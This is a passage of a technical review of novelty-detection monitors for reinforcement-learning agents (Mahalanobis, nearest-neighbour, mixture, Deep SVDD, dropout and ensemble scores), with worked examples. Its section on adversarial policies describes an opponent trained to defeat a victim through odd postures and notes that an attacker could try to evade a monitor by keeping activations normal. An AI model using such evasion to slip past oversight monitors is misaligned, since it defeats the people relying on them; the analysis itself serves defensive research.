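Many networks use *rectified* units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A Gaussian distribution describes their activations badly, because they are never negative and are often sparse, meaning that each unit is zero on most screens. If a unit is active on 1% of normal screens, always at the same strength, then its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean when active is 0.99/0.01, or 99, whatever that strength is. With 50 independent units like this, at least one is active on about 40% of normal screens, and the score is then at least 99, above the threshold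 of 67.5. A monitor designed for 5% false alarms would therefore produce about 40%. Real units are neither independent nor so uniform, but the error can be large. Rotating the features with PCA while keeping all 50 dimensions would not help, because rotation doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance. Dropping dimensions might help a little, since each remaining one mixes many units and a mixture tends to look more bell-shaped than its parts.

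Some units are zero on every reference screen. Their variance is zero, so the covariance matrix is *singular*, which means that it has no inverse and the distance is undefined. There are several ways round this, and they disagree about what should happen when such a unit suddenly becomes active:

- PCA gives the unit no weight in any direction that varied, so its activation doesn't affect the score at all.
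- A pseudo-inverse, which inverts only the directions with some variance, also ignores it.
- Adding a small constant to every variance makes the score depend on the constant. An activation of 0.5 contributes 250 to the squared distance if the constant is 0.001, but 2.5 if it is 0.1.

A unit becoming active for the first time is one of the clearest signs of novelty that features can give, and the first two remedies discard it. PCA also doesn't always make the covariance matrix invertible. The value networks that Kumar and colleagues studied sometimes had as few as 20 active directions, and the covariance of such features is still nearly singular after a reduction to 50 dimensions. The covariance for a single action can also be nearly singular if its screens are all alike, even if the features as a whole vary in more than 50 directions.

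The third problem is that the novelty score M(s) does not in general follow a chi-squared distribution, although a proposition in the preprint by Zhang and colleagues states that it does. For a normal screen on which the agent chose "left", the distance to the "left" mean follows that distribution under the Gaussian assumption. But M(s) is the smallest of the distances to all the action means, so it is less than or equal to the distance to the "left" mean.

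Taking the minimum distance over actions can lower the false alarm rate, as an example with one feature and two actions shows. Suppose the feature has mean 0 for the first action, mean 2 for the second, and variance 1 for both. The 95% chi-squared threshold for a single squared distance is 3.84. A screen from the first action exceeds this threshold, measured from its own action's mean, if its feature is below −1.96 or above 1.96, which happens 5% of the time. But a feature of 2.5 is only 0.5 from the second action's mean, so its minimum squared distance is 0.25 and it raises no alarm. Only features below −1.96 or above 3.96 raise one, which happens for about 2.5% of screens from the first action. The chi-squared threshold would give the intended 5% rate if the two means were very far apart or the two distributions were identical.

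Taking the minimum therefore makes the monitor raise fewer false alarms than intended, while sparse units and small samples can make it raise more. These errors may not cancel, so we can't predict the false alarm rate from the theoretical threshold alone.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) call the method MDX in the journal version of the work, *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and add a version that doesn't assume any particular distribution. It uses *conformal inference*, which compares a new score with the scores of known normal cases. In the basic form, if 39 out of 999 held-out normal scores are at least as high as the new one, the new observation gets a p-value of (39 + 1)/1,000, or 0.04, and a monitor with a 5% limit raises the alarm. The false alarm rate then stays within that limit even if the features are far from Gaussian, provided that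 the new normal case and the held-out cases are interchangeable. Consecutive screens from one game resemble each other too much to meet that condition fully. Conformal inference also doesn't change the order of the scores, so a better threshold won't help detect a novel screen that scores lower than most normal ones.

### The Atari results

The 2021 preprint tests the plain and robust scores on six Atari games with three kinds of abnormal screen: random outliers, adversarial outliers, and screens from a different game. The test sets are balanced, so chance accuracy is 50%.

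| Agent | Abnormal screens | Plain score | Robust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Asterix screens | 50.4% | 90.6% |
| Breakout | weakest adversarial perturbation | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| Asterix | Space Invaders screens | 49.4% | 46.4% |

The plain score caught most of the weakest adversarial perturbations but was useless on screens from another game, which a person would spot at a glance. This is probably because feature distances reflect only the network's response to an input, as with the image classifier that was shown dogs. An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation to change the network's output, so the perturbation has to change the features. Asterix screens are very different from Breakout screens, but no one chose them for their effect on this network. They may activate few of its units, or produce a mix of features that falls near the mean for one of the actions.

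The robust version greatly improved detection for the Breakout agent on Asterix screens, but it didn't help for the Asterix agent on Space Invaders screens and may have made detection worse. The preprint's appendix gives slightly different figures for the same settings, so small gaps, such as the one between 90.6% and 90.8%, may not mean much.

In the appendix, the robust score's accuracy for the Breakout agent on Asterix screens fell to chance when 1% of the data was contaminated. A method that fits only the most compact part of a reference set should in theory be able to ignore one bad screen in a hundred, so something else in the procedure must be fragile. It may be PCA, since ordinary PCA isn't robust and a few extreme screens can change which 50 directions it keeps. Whatever the cause, the increase from 50.4% to 90.6% seems to depend on having a very clean reference set, which would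 be hard to guarantee outside a game.

Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise work of this type for applying a traditional detector to feature vectors and for assuming an unrealistic adversary. I think both points are fair. The method scores each screen separately, although an agent acts over a sequence of steps. An attacker who can edit the exact pixels an agent receives also needs a lot of access to the system. Screens from another game are unrealistic too, since a real camera is more likely to get dirty than to show a different world. In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues partly address this criticism by extending the tests to classical control tasks and autonomous driving scenarios.

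### What an accuracy of 50% leaves open

On a balanced test set, accuracy depends only on the gap between the detection rate (the share of abnormal screens that set off the alarm) and the false alarm rate:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the plain score on Asterix screens, the gap is 0.8 percentage points. The monitor could have flagged 5% of normal screens and 5.8% of abnormal ones, or 99% and 99.8%. The fixed threshold fails to separate the groups in both cases, but it may be much too high in the first and much too low in the second.

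Neither case shows how well the score ranks the screens. Suppose all the normal screens score between 20 and 40, all the abnormal ones score between 45 and 60, and the threshold is 67.5. The monitor never raises the alarm, so its accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is 1. Lowering the threshold to 42 would raise its accuracy to 100%. If instead 5% of normal screens and 5.8% of abnormal ones exceed the threshold, the AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.95.

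The robust score's accuracy of 90.6% implies a gap of 81.2 points between its detection rate and its false alarm rate, so it must have caught at least 81.2% of the Asterix screens, with a false alarm rate of no more than 18.8%. Its accuracy on the weakest adversarial perturbation was almost the same, at 90.8%. It may have caught nearly everything in both tests and lost accuracy through false alarms on about 18% of normal Breakout screens. That rate would be too high for most uses, and it is about what one would expect if the robust fit had left out a legitimate part of the game. The accuracies alone can't confirm this explanation, but the false alarm rates would show whether it is right.

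The Asterix agent's 46.4% corresponds to a gap of −7.2 points, which is worse than random guessing at the threshold used. The robust score flagged normal Asterix screens more often than Space Invaders screens, so it must have flagged at least 7.2% of the normal screens. A different threshold might do better, but this result is harder to attribute to bad calibration, because the most extreme scores belonged disproportionately to normal screens.

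This also makes it hard to tell whether the robust version improves the score itself. The robust covariance is usually smaller, which raises all the distances. If the plain version already scored Asterix screens higher than Breakout screens, but still below the threshold, raising every score could increase accuracy from 50.4% to 90.6% without improving the ranking. Comparing the AUROC of both versions would show whether the ranking improved.

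### Agents with continuous actions

A robot arm's policy outputs a list of numbers, such as one torque for each joint, instead of choosing among actions like "left", "right" and "stay", so there are no action classes to fit. Zhang and colleagues say in the preprint that their method extends to DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm for continuous actions, but they don't explain how. There are three obvious ways to extend it.

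The simplest option is to fit one Gaussian to all the features, but this fails when the agent has several distinct kinds of behaviour. In the earlier single-feature example, suppose the means of −3 and +3, each with a variance of 1, now belong to "reach" and "retreat". The two behaviours together have a mean of 0 and a variance of 10. A feature of exactly 0 almost never occurs in normal operation, but its squared distance to the overall mean is 0, the most normal score possible. Its squared distance is 9 when calculated with either behaviour's own mean and variance, well above the 95% threshold of 3.84.

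Developers could also divide each action into bins and treat every combination as a class. Six joints with five bins each would give 15,625 classes, most of which would have too few reference observations to estimate a covariance. Clustering the features into a few groups would be more practical, although the groups would not correspond to actions.

The third way is to let the expected features vary smoothly with the action. If features and actions are jointly Gaussian, the expected features for an action a are

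μ(a) = μ_f + C_fa C_aa⁻¹ (a − μ_a),

where μ_f and μ_a are the mean features and the mean action, C_aa is the covariance of the actions, and C_fa is the covariance between features and actions. The monitor then measures how far f(s) lies from μ(a). There is a catch when the actor's output layer is linear. The features determine the action exactly, so for a given action the features can't vary in the directions that control it. The covariance that remains has no inverse, and a monitor that drops those directions examines only the parts of the features that have no effect on the action. It would detect an unusual way of arriving at an ordinary action, but it would miss an extreme action unless it also checked how unusual the action itself was.

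Other work doesn't use policy features, and so doesn't need action classes. Monitors can compute Mahalanobis distances on raw states, or on the output of a separately trained encoder, as *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection* does.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues (2021) proposed a change to the score for image classifiers that bears directly on the problem of low-variance directions. It subtracts a second distance, measured to a single "background" Gaussian that ignores the class labels:

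relative distance = minimum over c of (D_c²(s) − D₀²(s))

D₀² is the squared distance to the mean of all the reference features, computed with their overall covariance. The class Gaussians share one covariance matrix in this method.

For example, an agent might have two equally common actions and two features. The first feature separates the actions, with a mean of −3 for one and +3 for the other, and a variance of 1 around each mean. The second feature is independent of the action, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01. Over both actions together, the first feature has a variance of 10 and the second still has a variance of 0.01.

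| Features | Distance to nearest action | Distance to background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), a typical "right" screen | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| (3, 1), shifted along the quiet feature | 100 | 100.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), between the two actions | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The screen that has shifted along the quiet feature has by far the highest ordinary distance. In the relative distance, the two large terms cancel, so that screen scores exactly the same as a typical one. The screen that doesn't clearly belong to either action has the highest relative distance.

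For a policy, the relative distance would remove one cause of false alarms, because it ignores a new background colour if the colour moves the features only in directions that don't distinguish one action from another. But it would also ignore a broken sensor or an unfamiliar obstacle that moves the features only in those directions. This could easily happen with an obstacle the agent has never met, since the agent has had no reason to connect it with any action.

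## Nearest-neighbour, density and learned-boundary scores

A Mahalanobis monitor reduces the reference set to a mean and a covariance matrix for each action. A nearest-neighbour monitor instead keeps the individual observations and measures the distance from a new observation to the closest one. It doesn't assume that the features follow any particular distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), which developed the method for image classifiers, lists this as one of the method's main advantages.

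For an agent, the method has four steps:

1. **Normalise the features.** Divide f(s) by its length to get z(s) = f(s)/‖f(s)‖, a point at distance 1 from the origin.
2. **Store the reference set.** Keep z(s) for every observation recorded under normal conditions.
3. **Find the k-th neighbour.** Measure the distance from the new observation's z(s) to every stored point, sort the distances, and take the k-th smallest as the novelty score.
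4. **Apply a threshold.** Raise the alarm if the score exceeds it.

Normalising keeps the direction of the features and removes their size. Without it, observations with strong activations would tend to have more distant neighbours than observations with weak ones, whether or not they were novel. But size also affects the policy's action probabilities, which depend on w_c · f(s). The feature vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8) and get the same score, although the second can make the most likely action much more probable. Features that are all zero, as in a collapsed network, can't be normalised.

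Choosing k involves a compromise. With k = 1, a single corrupted screen in the reference set makes every later screen with the same fault look normal, while with k = 10 it would take ten such screens. But with k = 10, a legitimate situation that appears only five times in the reference set gets a high score, because its tenth neighbour has to come from some other situation.

### Two clusters with nothing between them

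The earlier robot arm has a single feature that is near −3 for "reach" and near +3 for "retreat". In this example, its reference set holds the ten values ±2.6, ±2.8, ±3.0, ±3.2 and ±3.4, which have mean 0 and variance 9.08. The example omits normalisation, which would turn every value of a single feature into −1 or +1. The table compares a single Gaussian with a nearest-neighbour score that uses k = 3.

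| New value | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Distance to third neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, an ordinary retreat | 1.06 | 0.3 |
| 4.5, beyond the retreat cluster | 2.23 | 1.5 |
| 0, in the empty middle | 0 | 2.8 |

Unlike the Gaussian, the nearest-neighbour score ranks the empty middle as the most novel of the three. Fitting one Gaussian per action would solve the problem here, but a single action can cover several kinds of situation. In Breakout, the agent may stay put because the ball is far away or because the paddle is already in the right place. The nearest-neighbour score can handle such groups without anyone having to identify them.

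### Consecutive frames and rare states

An agent's reference set consists of episodes in which each frame is nearly a copy of the one before, unlike an image classifier's set of separate photographs, so developers have to put each episode entirely in the reference set or entirely in the held-out data. Suppose consecutive frames have features 0.01 apart, while the closest match in a different episode is typically 0.2 away. If developers shuffle all the frames and hold out half to set the threshold, most held-out frames will have a neighbour in the reference set from a moment earlier or later in the same episode. The threshold might then come out at 0.03, and nearly every frame of a new, normal episode would exceed it. Test episodes also have to be kept out of the reference set, since testing on shuffled frames would make the detector look much better than it is.

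Near-duplicate frames also mean that the k nearest neighbours may not represent k separate situations. At fifteen frames a second, a three-second pause produces 45 almost identical frames, so one unusual episode can supply all ten neighbours. Developers could avoid this by storing only about every tenth frame, or by counting at most one neighbour per episode.

Rare but normal states are harder to deal with. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that distance-based methods assume novel inputs lie relatively far from normal data. Rare normal inputs do too. If the reference set has n points and their density near s is q, then a ball of radius r around s contains about n × q × V × r^d of them, where d is the number of dimensions in which the features vary and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Setting this equal to k gives the distance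 to the k-th neighbour:

r_k ≈ (k / (n × q × V))^(1/d)

If an agent visits one state a hundredth as often as another, the rarer state's k-th nearest neighbour is 100^(1/d) times as far away, where d is the number of dimensions in which the features vary. That is ten times as far in two dimensions, but only about 1.26 times as far in twenty. A detector may therefore raise more false alarms in rare situations, such as the last few bricks in Breakout, when the agent's features have low rank. A nearest-neighbour score is a density estimate in another form, so it can't tell a rare state from a novel one if both lie in equally sparse regions. Recording more episodes helps only if they contain more of the rare states.

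Storage and search are manageable for most agents. A hundred episodes of a thousand steps, with 512 features per step, take up about 205 megabytes at four bytes per number. Comparing a new observation with all of them takes about 51 million multiplications. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, approximate search can take milliseconds even with billions of stored images. That would be fast enough for an agent that acts fifteen times a second, but it might be too slow for a controller that sends a thousand commands a second. A billion uncompressed sets of 512 features would also need about two terabytes of memory.

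There is little direct evidence on how well nearest-neighbour scores work with the features of reinforcement learning agents. The method's reputation comes from image classifiers, and recent work on robot policies has mostly tried other scores. For instance, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) adds noise, colour shifts, blur or obstructions to a robot's camera images partway through a task. It decodes task progress from the policy's features and treats a stall in the decoded progress as a sign of novelty.

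The closest comparison uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every reference point and sums them. In their work on transitions, Mittag and colleagues report detection scores of 0.509, 0.554 and 0.536 for this method in three comparisons, against 0.504, 0.537 and 0.522 for a Mahalanobis distance. The more flexible method scored slightly higher each time, but both stayed close to chance. A better description of the normal data can't help much when the novel data hardly differ from it in the monitor's inputs.

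### Gaussian mixtures and opponents that fall over

A Gaussian mixture is a compromise between one Gaussian and a stored copy of every observation. It describes the features as a weighted sum of several Gaussians,

p(f) = Σ_j π_j × N(f; μ_j, C_j),

where N is the Gaussian density and each component j has its own weight π_j, mean μ_j and covariance C_j. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each reference point is to belong to each component and recomputing the components from those estimates. The novelty score is −log p(f). In the robot-arm example, a mixture with one component per cluster gives scores of about 0.4 for the ordinary retreat, 14.4 for the value of 4.5, and 55.9 for the empty middle.

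In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) fitted mixture models to the activations of agents under attack. The agents were simulated robots playing two-player games, such as a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling, and a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. Each had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of its opponents. The attackers could not alter the victim's observations directly, so they trained an opponent for 20 million steps to beat one fixed victim, using the victim's actions but not its weights or activations.

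In the blocking game, the trained attacker won 86% of episodes without standing up, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner failed to get past. Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical value. Against this "masked" runner, the normal opponent's win rate rose to 78%, but the runner won 99% of its games against the attacker. So the attack worked mainly through what the runner observed.

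They recorded the victims' activations for 20,000 time steps against each kind of opponent, including normal opponents, one that acted randomly, and the attacker. They fitted a 20-component mixture to the activations from games against one normal opponent, keeping separate data from the same opponent for validation, and measured how likely the activations from each kind of game were under the mixture. Activations against the attacker fell well outside the distribution of those against normal opponents. They also typically varied more from one time step to the next, so a monitor that examined several steps together might detect such an attack more easily.

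This is some of the better evidence that a policy's features can reflect a task-relevant shift. The attacker did not need to alter pixels or sensor readings, and each observation was physically possible. But unfamiliar opponents are often harmless, so an alarm for one would often have been unnecessary. Gleave and colleagues found that opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in sumo and the blocking game, though they won 30% to 50% in the penalty shootout.

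The attackers also had no reason to keep the victim's activations normal, because their reward depended only on winning. An attacker penalised for raising the monitor's score might find a less conspicuous way to win, but the experiment did not test this.

A mixture of 20 components, each with a full covariance matrix over 512 features, has about 2.6 million parameters, far more than 20,000 time steps can determine reliably. Near-duplicate frames can also make a component collapse. If the agent stands still for fifty frames with the same features, one component can shrink onto that single point. Its variance approaches zero and its density there approaches infinity, so the fit appears to improve even though the component is wasted. Adding a small constant to every variance prevents this, but the scores then depend on that constant, as Mahalanobis distances do.

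### Learning a boundary

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) trains a second network to draw normal data together. The second network, h, takes an input x, which may be the agent's features, and outputs another list of numbers. Training adjusts h to minimise the average squared distance from its outputs to a fixed centre c:

loss = average of ‖h(x) − c‖² over the reference set

A new input's novelty score is its squared distance from the centre c, and the threshold sets the radius of the sphere within which inputs count as normal. The pytorch-ood software tutorial *Deep One-Class Learning* explains that the hope is that the network will map only normal inputs close to the centre.

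In the robot-arm example, the network could learn h(f) = |f|, with c = 3. This maps both clusters to values near 3, so one small sphere around 3 covers them. The empty middle then gets a score of 9, and the ordinary retreat gets a score of 0.01.

The loss doesn't guarantee a useful answer, because training never includes a novel example. If h mapped every input to c, the loss would be zero but the detector would be useless. A network whose layers have adjustable constants (biases) can easily learn this by setting its weights to zero and its last bias to c. PyOD, a library of outlier detectors, omits biases from its Deep SVDD layers. This removes the simplest form of the problem, but h can still ignore a direction in which the reference data never varied.

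Random network distillation also learns from normal data alone, but doesn't use a centre. It trains a predictor network to reproduce, on normal data, the outputs of a target network whose random weights never change. The score is the distance between the two networks' outputs, which should be small for inputs like the training data and larger for others. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies this to the observation embeddings of robot policies, the internal features a policy computes from its observations before it generates an action. The training data came from only a few successful runs. The two networks have more than 31 million weights in total, or about 126 megabytes at four bytes each, so a learned score may not need much less memory than a stored reference set.

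### Deciding when to hand over to an expert

*YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest test of Deep SVDD on agent features. YRC stands for "yield and request control". At each step, either the agent (the "novice") or an expert acts. The benchmark scores methods by reward, with a penalty for expert help, so a detector with a good AUROC can still do badly.

The benchmark has 19 environments: three small grid worlds, 11 Procgen games, and five simulated robot tasks in which an arm follows written instructions. The novice trains on easier or more familiar versions than those used in the test. For the test, one grid grows from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 squares, the Procgen games switch from easy to hard levels, and the robot tasks introduce new shapes and colours. The expert is an agent trained on the test versions or, in the robot tasks, a hand-written program.

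The comparison covers 23 methods:

- Three use fixed rules: always the novice, always the expert, or a coin toss at every step.
- One requests the expert at random, at a rate chosen to give the best results in validation.
- Five calculate the novice's confidence from its outputs, such as the highest action probability or the gap between the two highest.
- Seven use Deep SVDD, with raw observations, the novice's hidden features, its action probabilities, or any combination of these as input.
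- Seven train a separate reinforcement learning policy to decide who acts, with the same seven choices of input. These "oracle" policies practise with the real expert in the test environments, so they indicate what is achievable.

The other methods need thresholds chosen without access to the expert or the test environments. To choose them, Danesh and colleagues build a weaker version of the novice, with half as much training in the games and 10 demonstrations instead of 100 in the robot tasks. The weaker version stands in for the novice, and the real novice stands in for the expert. In most environments, thresholds chosen this way were nearly as good as those chosen with real test conditions. However, Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weaker novice, so choosing a threshold may be harder in other environments.

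The most successful methods each came first in only three of the 19 environments, and random requests beat more sophisticated methods in several. Three wins may be due to chance. If the 16 methods other than the oracles were equally good and luck decided each winner, we would expect one or two of them to win at least three times.

The confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, with the largest gaps in Procgen and the robot tasks. One likely reason is that the test conditions differ from training throughout, so a perfect novelty detector would flag almost every step and call the expert continuously, even when the novice could manage. The novice's confidence varies within an episode, so it can help identify when calling the expert is worthwhile.

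The set-up may also have put Deep SVDD at a disadvantage. Danesh and colleagues used PyOD's default settings without tuning. They set thresholds for the confidence scores at every tenth percentile, but spaced those for Deep SVDD evenly between the lowest and highest scores. If scores range from 0 to 10 but 99% lie between 0 and 1, only two of eleven evenly spaced thresholds fall within that lower range. The preprint's appendix also reverses the comparison, saying that the novice hands over when its Deep SVDD score is *below* the threshold. The main text describes it correctly, so this is probably a slip in the description, but the same mistake in the code would have sent the most familiar states to the expert.

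#### Hidden features against raw observations

The oracle policies give the clearest comparison of inputs. In 15 of the 19 environments, those given raw observations did better than those given only the novice's hidden features or action probabilities. The gap was smaller in the grid worlds, where observations are compact and symbolic. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to do its task doesn't seem to acquire uncertainty information that is both useful and easy to extract.

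This fits the earlier argument that training for control can discard information, but the comparison isn't entirely even. A policy that takes raw images as input trains its own image-processing layers to decide when to hand over, while one that takes hidden features relies on layers from the novice that were trained for a different purpose. Some of the 15 wins may therefore come from the extra trainable layers rather than from information missing in the features.

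The result also doesn't carry over directly to novelty detection. Unlike an oracle, Deep SVDD doesn't learn from reward which parts of an image matter, so it may respond to any unfamiliar background. PyOD's version also uses fully connected layers, which are poorly suited to images. In LavaGap, a grid world where stepping into lava ends the episode, the Deep SVDD detector that came closest to the oracles used hidden features and action probabilities, without raw observations. That is only one environment, but it suggests that the best input for a trained decision rule may not be the best one for a novelty score.

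In one of the robot tasks, packing pairs of objects into boxes, performance depended greatly on the rule applied to the features. The weakest oracle on this task received only the novice's action probabilities and scored 0.83. The best method without oracle access also calculated its confidence score from the novice's action outputs, but scored 0.73. The probabilities contained more information about when to call the expert than the fixed formulas extracted, although the oracle needed practice with the expert in the test environment to learn to use it.

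## Dropout-based uncertainty in value and policy networks

Distances and densities measure where an observation's features lie relative to the reference set. With dropout, the monitor instead runs the agent's network several times on the same observation, disabling random parts each time, and measures how much the output changes.

Developers originally used dropout only during training, to stop a network from relying too heavily on a few units. Dropout sets each unit to zero with probability p, the *dropout rate*, at each training step, and all units normally stay on after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving dropout on after training and using the spread of the outputs over repeated runs on the same input as a measure of uncertainty. They showed that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability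 to every model that could explain the data instead of choosing a single best one. Under this interpretation, each random pattern of disabled units is one plausible network.

The method is called *Monte Carlo dropout*. If V_t(s) is the value that the network predicts for observation s on pass t, and V̄(s) is the average over T passes, the novelty score is

variance(s) = (1/T) × Σ_t (V_t(s) − V̄(s))².

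Here are five passes for two Breakout screens, with invented numbers.

| | Values predicted in five passes | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal screen | 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 9.9, 10.2 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Novel screen | 4, 13, 9, 16, 8 | 10 | 17.2 |

The two averages are the same, so the predicted value alone would not distinguish the screens. The variance is meant to capture *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of training data and would shrink with more of it.

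Five passes are too few in practice. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, a variance estimate is typically off by about 47% with 10 passes and about 16% with 80. The passes can run in parallel. A bigger practical obstacle is that the agent has to be trained with dropout. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro found it hard to choose a dropout rate at which their agents could still learn the task.

### What makes the variance rise

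The simplest case has dropout only in the penultimate layer. Suppose the network multiplies the active units by 1/(1 − p) to make up for the missing ones, and unit i contributes w_i f_i to the predicted value. The variance over all possible dropout patterns is then

p/(1 − p) × Σ_i (w_i f_i)².

With a dropout rate of 10%, a value of 10 made up of a hundred contributions of 0.1 has a variance of 0.11. If the same value comes from two contributions of 5, the variance is 5.6. Training favours the first arrangement, because the average squared error over dropout patterns equals

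(average prediction − target)² + variance.

Training lowers the variance of the network's predictions under dropout on the screens it uses, but has no direct effect on other screens. If a novel screen strongly activates just a few units, the prediction depends on those few and its variance rises.

However, the formula doesn't use the reference set, so a large change in the features doesn't necessarily raise the dropout variance. For example, a network might have two features, each with a weight of 1 and a dropout rate of 10%. Under normal conditions, the features average (3, 4), are uncorrelated, and each have a variance of 1.

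| Features | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), typical | 0 | 2.8 |
| (5, 0) | 20 | 2.8 |
| (6, 8) | 25 | 11.1 |
| (0, 0) | 25 | 0 |

The distance flags the last three rows because it exceeds the 95% threshold of 5.99 in each. The dropout variance is higher than usual only for (6, 8). The variance is zero for an observation that activates no units, so a screen from a different game would look familiar if the network barely responded to it. Conversely, when the ball is about to slip behind the wall in Breakout, strong activations and a high predicted value could produce a high variance even if the agent has seen such screens thousands of times.

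With dropout in earlier layers as well, the score can sometimes reveal a difference that the undisturbed features have lost.

### More data need not reduce the variance

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that a fixed dropout rate can't represent growing knowledge. Their argument has three steps:

1. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over the dataset, plus a penalty that doesn't depend on the amount of data.
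2. Copying every example a thousand times leaves the average unchanged, so the best weights stay the same.
3. The dropout rate stays the same as well, so the outputs vary exactly as much as before.

Their simplest example is a network that estimates the mean of some measurements by adding up d identical units. With dropout rate p, the standard deviation of its output is √(p/(d(1 − p))) times the prediction, or 2.9% of the prediction with 64 units and a 5% dropout rate. If the measurements average 10 and have a standard deviation of 1, the dropout uncertainty is about 0.29 after both ten measurements and a million, while the usual standard error falls from 0.32 to 0.001. If the measurements average zero, the dropout uncertainty is zero even after a single measurement.

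Osband and colleagues were mainly interested in exploration, which depends on whether an agent has tried an action often enough. A novelty monitor only has to score novel states higher than familiar ones, which it could do with a variance that never shrinks. The link between the uncertainty and the size of the prediction is a more serious problem for a monitor, because a state can have a low predicted value and still be novel.

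### Learning the dropout rate

Osband had raised the problem in a 2016 note, and the Bayesian reply came a year later. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that a fixed rate is a flaw. A network with a fixed rate can reduce its variance only by shrinking its weights, but it needs those weights to fit the data. They therefore learn a separate rate for each layer, along with the weights. For one layer, the loss is

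average prediction error + (1/N) × (weight penalty − K × H(p)),

where N is the number of training examples, K is the number of units in the layer, and H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). H is highest at p = 0.5, so the last term pushes the rate towards 50%.

Dividing by N weakens this push as data accumulate. In a layer of 64 units, raising the rate from 10% to 50% increases K × H(p) by about 23.6. With a hundred examples, that lowers the loss by 0.24, which may justify some extra prediction error. With a million examples, it lowers the loss by only 0.00002, so almost any drop in accuracy outweighs it.

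Ordinary dropout either disables a unit or doesn't, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow when it adjusts p. *Concrete dropout* replaces this choice with a smooth one, named after the Concrete distribution. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and reduces the unit's activation by the fraction

sigmoid((ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(u/(1 − u))) / t),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and t is a small constant such as 0.1. With p = 0.1, a draw of 0.5 gives a fraction of almost exactly 0, so the unit stays on. A draw of 0.95 gives 0.999, so the unit is effectively off. The switch happens around u = 0.9, which means that the unit is off about 10% of the time, as it should be.

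When Gal and colleagues increased the number of examples in an artificial dataset from 10 to 10,000, epistemic uncertainty fell and the learned dropout rates dropped from nearly 50% to between 20% and 40%. The same happened in a reinforcement learning task in which an agent balances a pendulum on a cart, though the network there predicted how the cart and pendulum would move, not future reward.

Osband and colleagues accept that learning the dropout rate improves the approximation in the long run, but note that there is no guarantee of how fast the uncertainty converges or how close it is to the exact Bayesian answer.

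A learned rate is also weak for novelty detection because each layer uses the same rate for all observations. Lowering it reduces the variance on novel screens as well as on familiar ones. In the penultimate-layer formula, cutting the rate from 10% to 1% with the weights unchanged divides every variance by 11, so the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same. Detection can improve only through changes in the weights or in the balance between layers.

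### When the targets are the network's own estimates

The reply works best when training targets are observed facts. *Deep Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2018) applies a learned dropout rate to a task in which every action earns an immediate reward, and argues that the data eventually outweigh the dropout term. A value network usually has to learn from targets that are partly its own estimates:

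target = reward + γ × highest predicted value at the next state

Suppose that state A always leads to state B, with no reward on the way and no discounting. The agent's estimate for B is 10, with a standard deviation of 3. The two states have the same value, so the estimate for A should be equally uncertain. Now suppose training treats the estimates for A and B as independent random variables and minimises the expected squared difference between them. If A's estimate has mean μ and standard deviation σ, that difference is

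(μ − 10)² + σ² + 3².

It is smallest when μ = 10 and σ = 0. The agent becomes completely certain about A, although it has only copied a guess about B. Osband and colleagues show that this happens even with perfect inference, so a better dropout rate can't fix it.

It's less clear how much this harms a novelty monitor. If A is familiar and B isn't, A should get a low novelty score. Passing B's uncertainty back to A would give an earlier warning, but it would also flag a familiar state. A more direct problem is that the targets keep moving during training, so the network may have to keep refitting states it has visited many times, and its variance on them may never settle. Learning from its own estimates can also lower the rank of the network's features, as described earlier.

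### Bootstrap ensembles

Most studies compare dropout with an ensemble of value estimators. In a *bootstrap ensemble*, each member learns from a different random sample of the agent's experience, and the novelty score is the variance of their predictions. "Bootstrap" here refers to statistical resampling, not to bootstrapping of value targets. The members learn to agree on familiar states because they share targets there, but training doesn't force them to agree elsewhere.

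Training ten full networks takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use one network with ten output layers, called heads. Head k computes its value from the shared features f(s) as w_k · f(s) + b_k. The variance between heads therefore depends only on f(s), so it can't be used to detect a change that leaves f(s) the same.

Ensemble members can also agree in states they have never seen. For example, if an agent has never received a reward, every member may learn to predict zero everywhere. Osband and colleagues therefore add a fixed random network, called a *prior*, to each member. Suppose two members have priors of +3 and −2 on a familiar screen with a target of 10. Training brings their trainable parts to 7 and 12, so both predict 10. On a novel screen, the trainable parts haven't learned to compensate for the priors, so the predictions tend to differ. If the priors process the observation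 through their own layers, the score no longer depends on f(s) alone. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) applies Bayesian networks to randomised value functions, the approach to exploration for which Osband and colleagues built their ensembles.

### The gridworld and moon-landing tests

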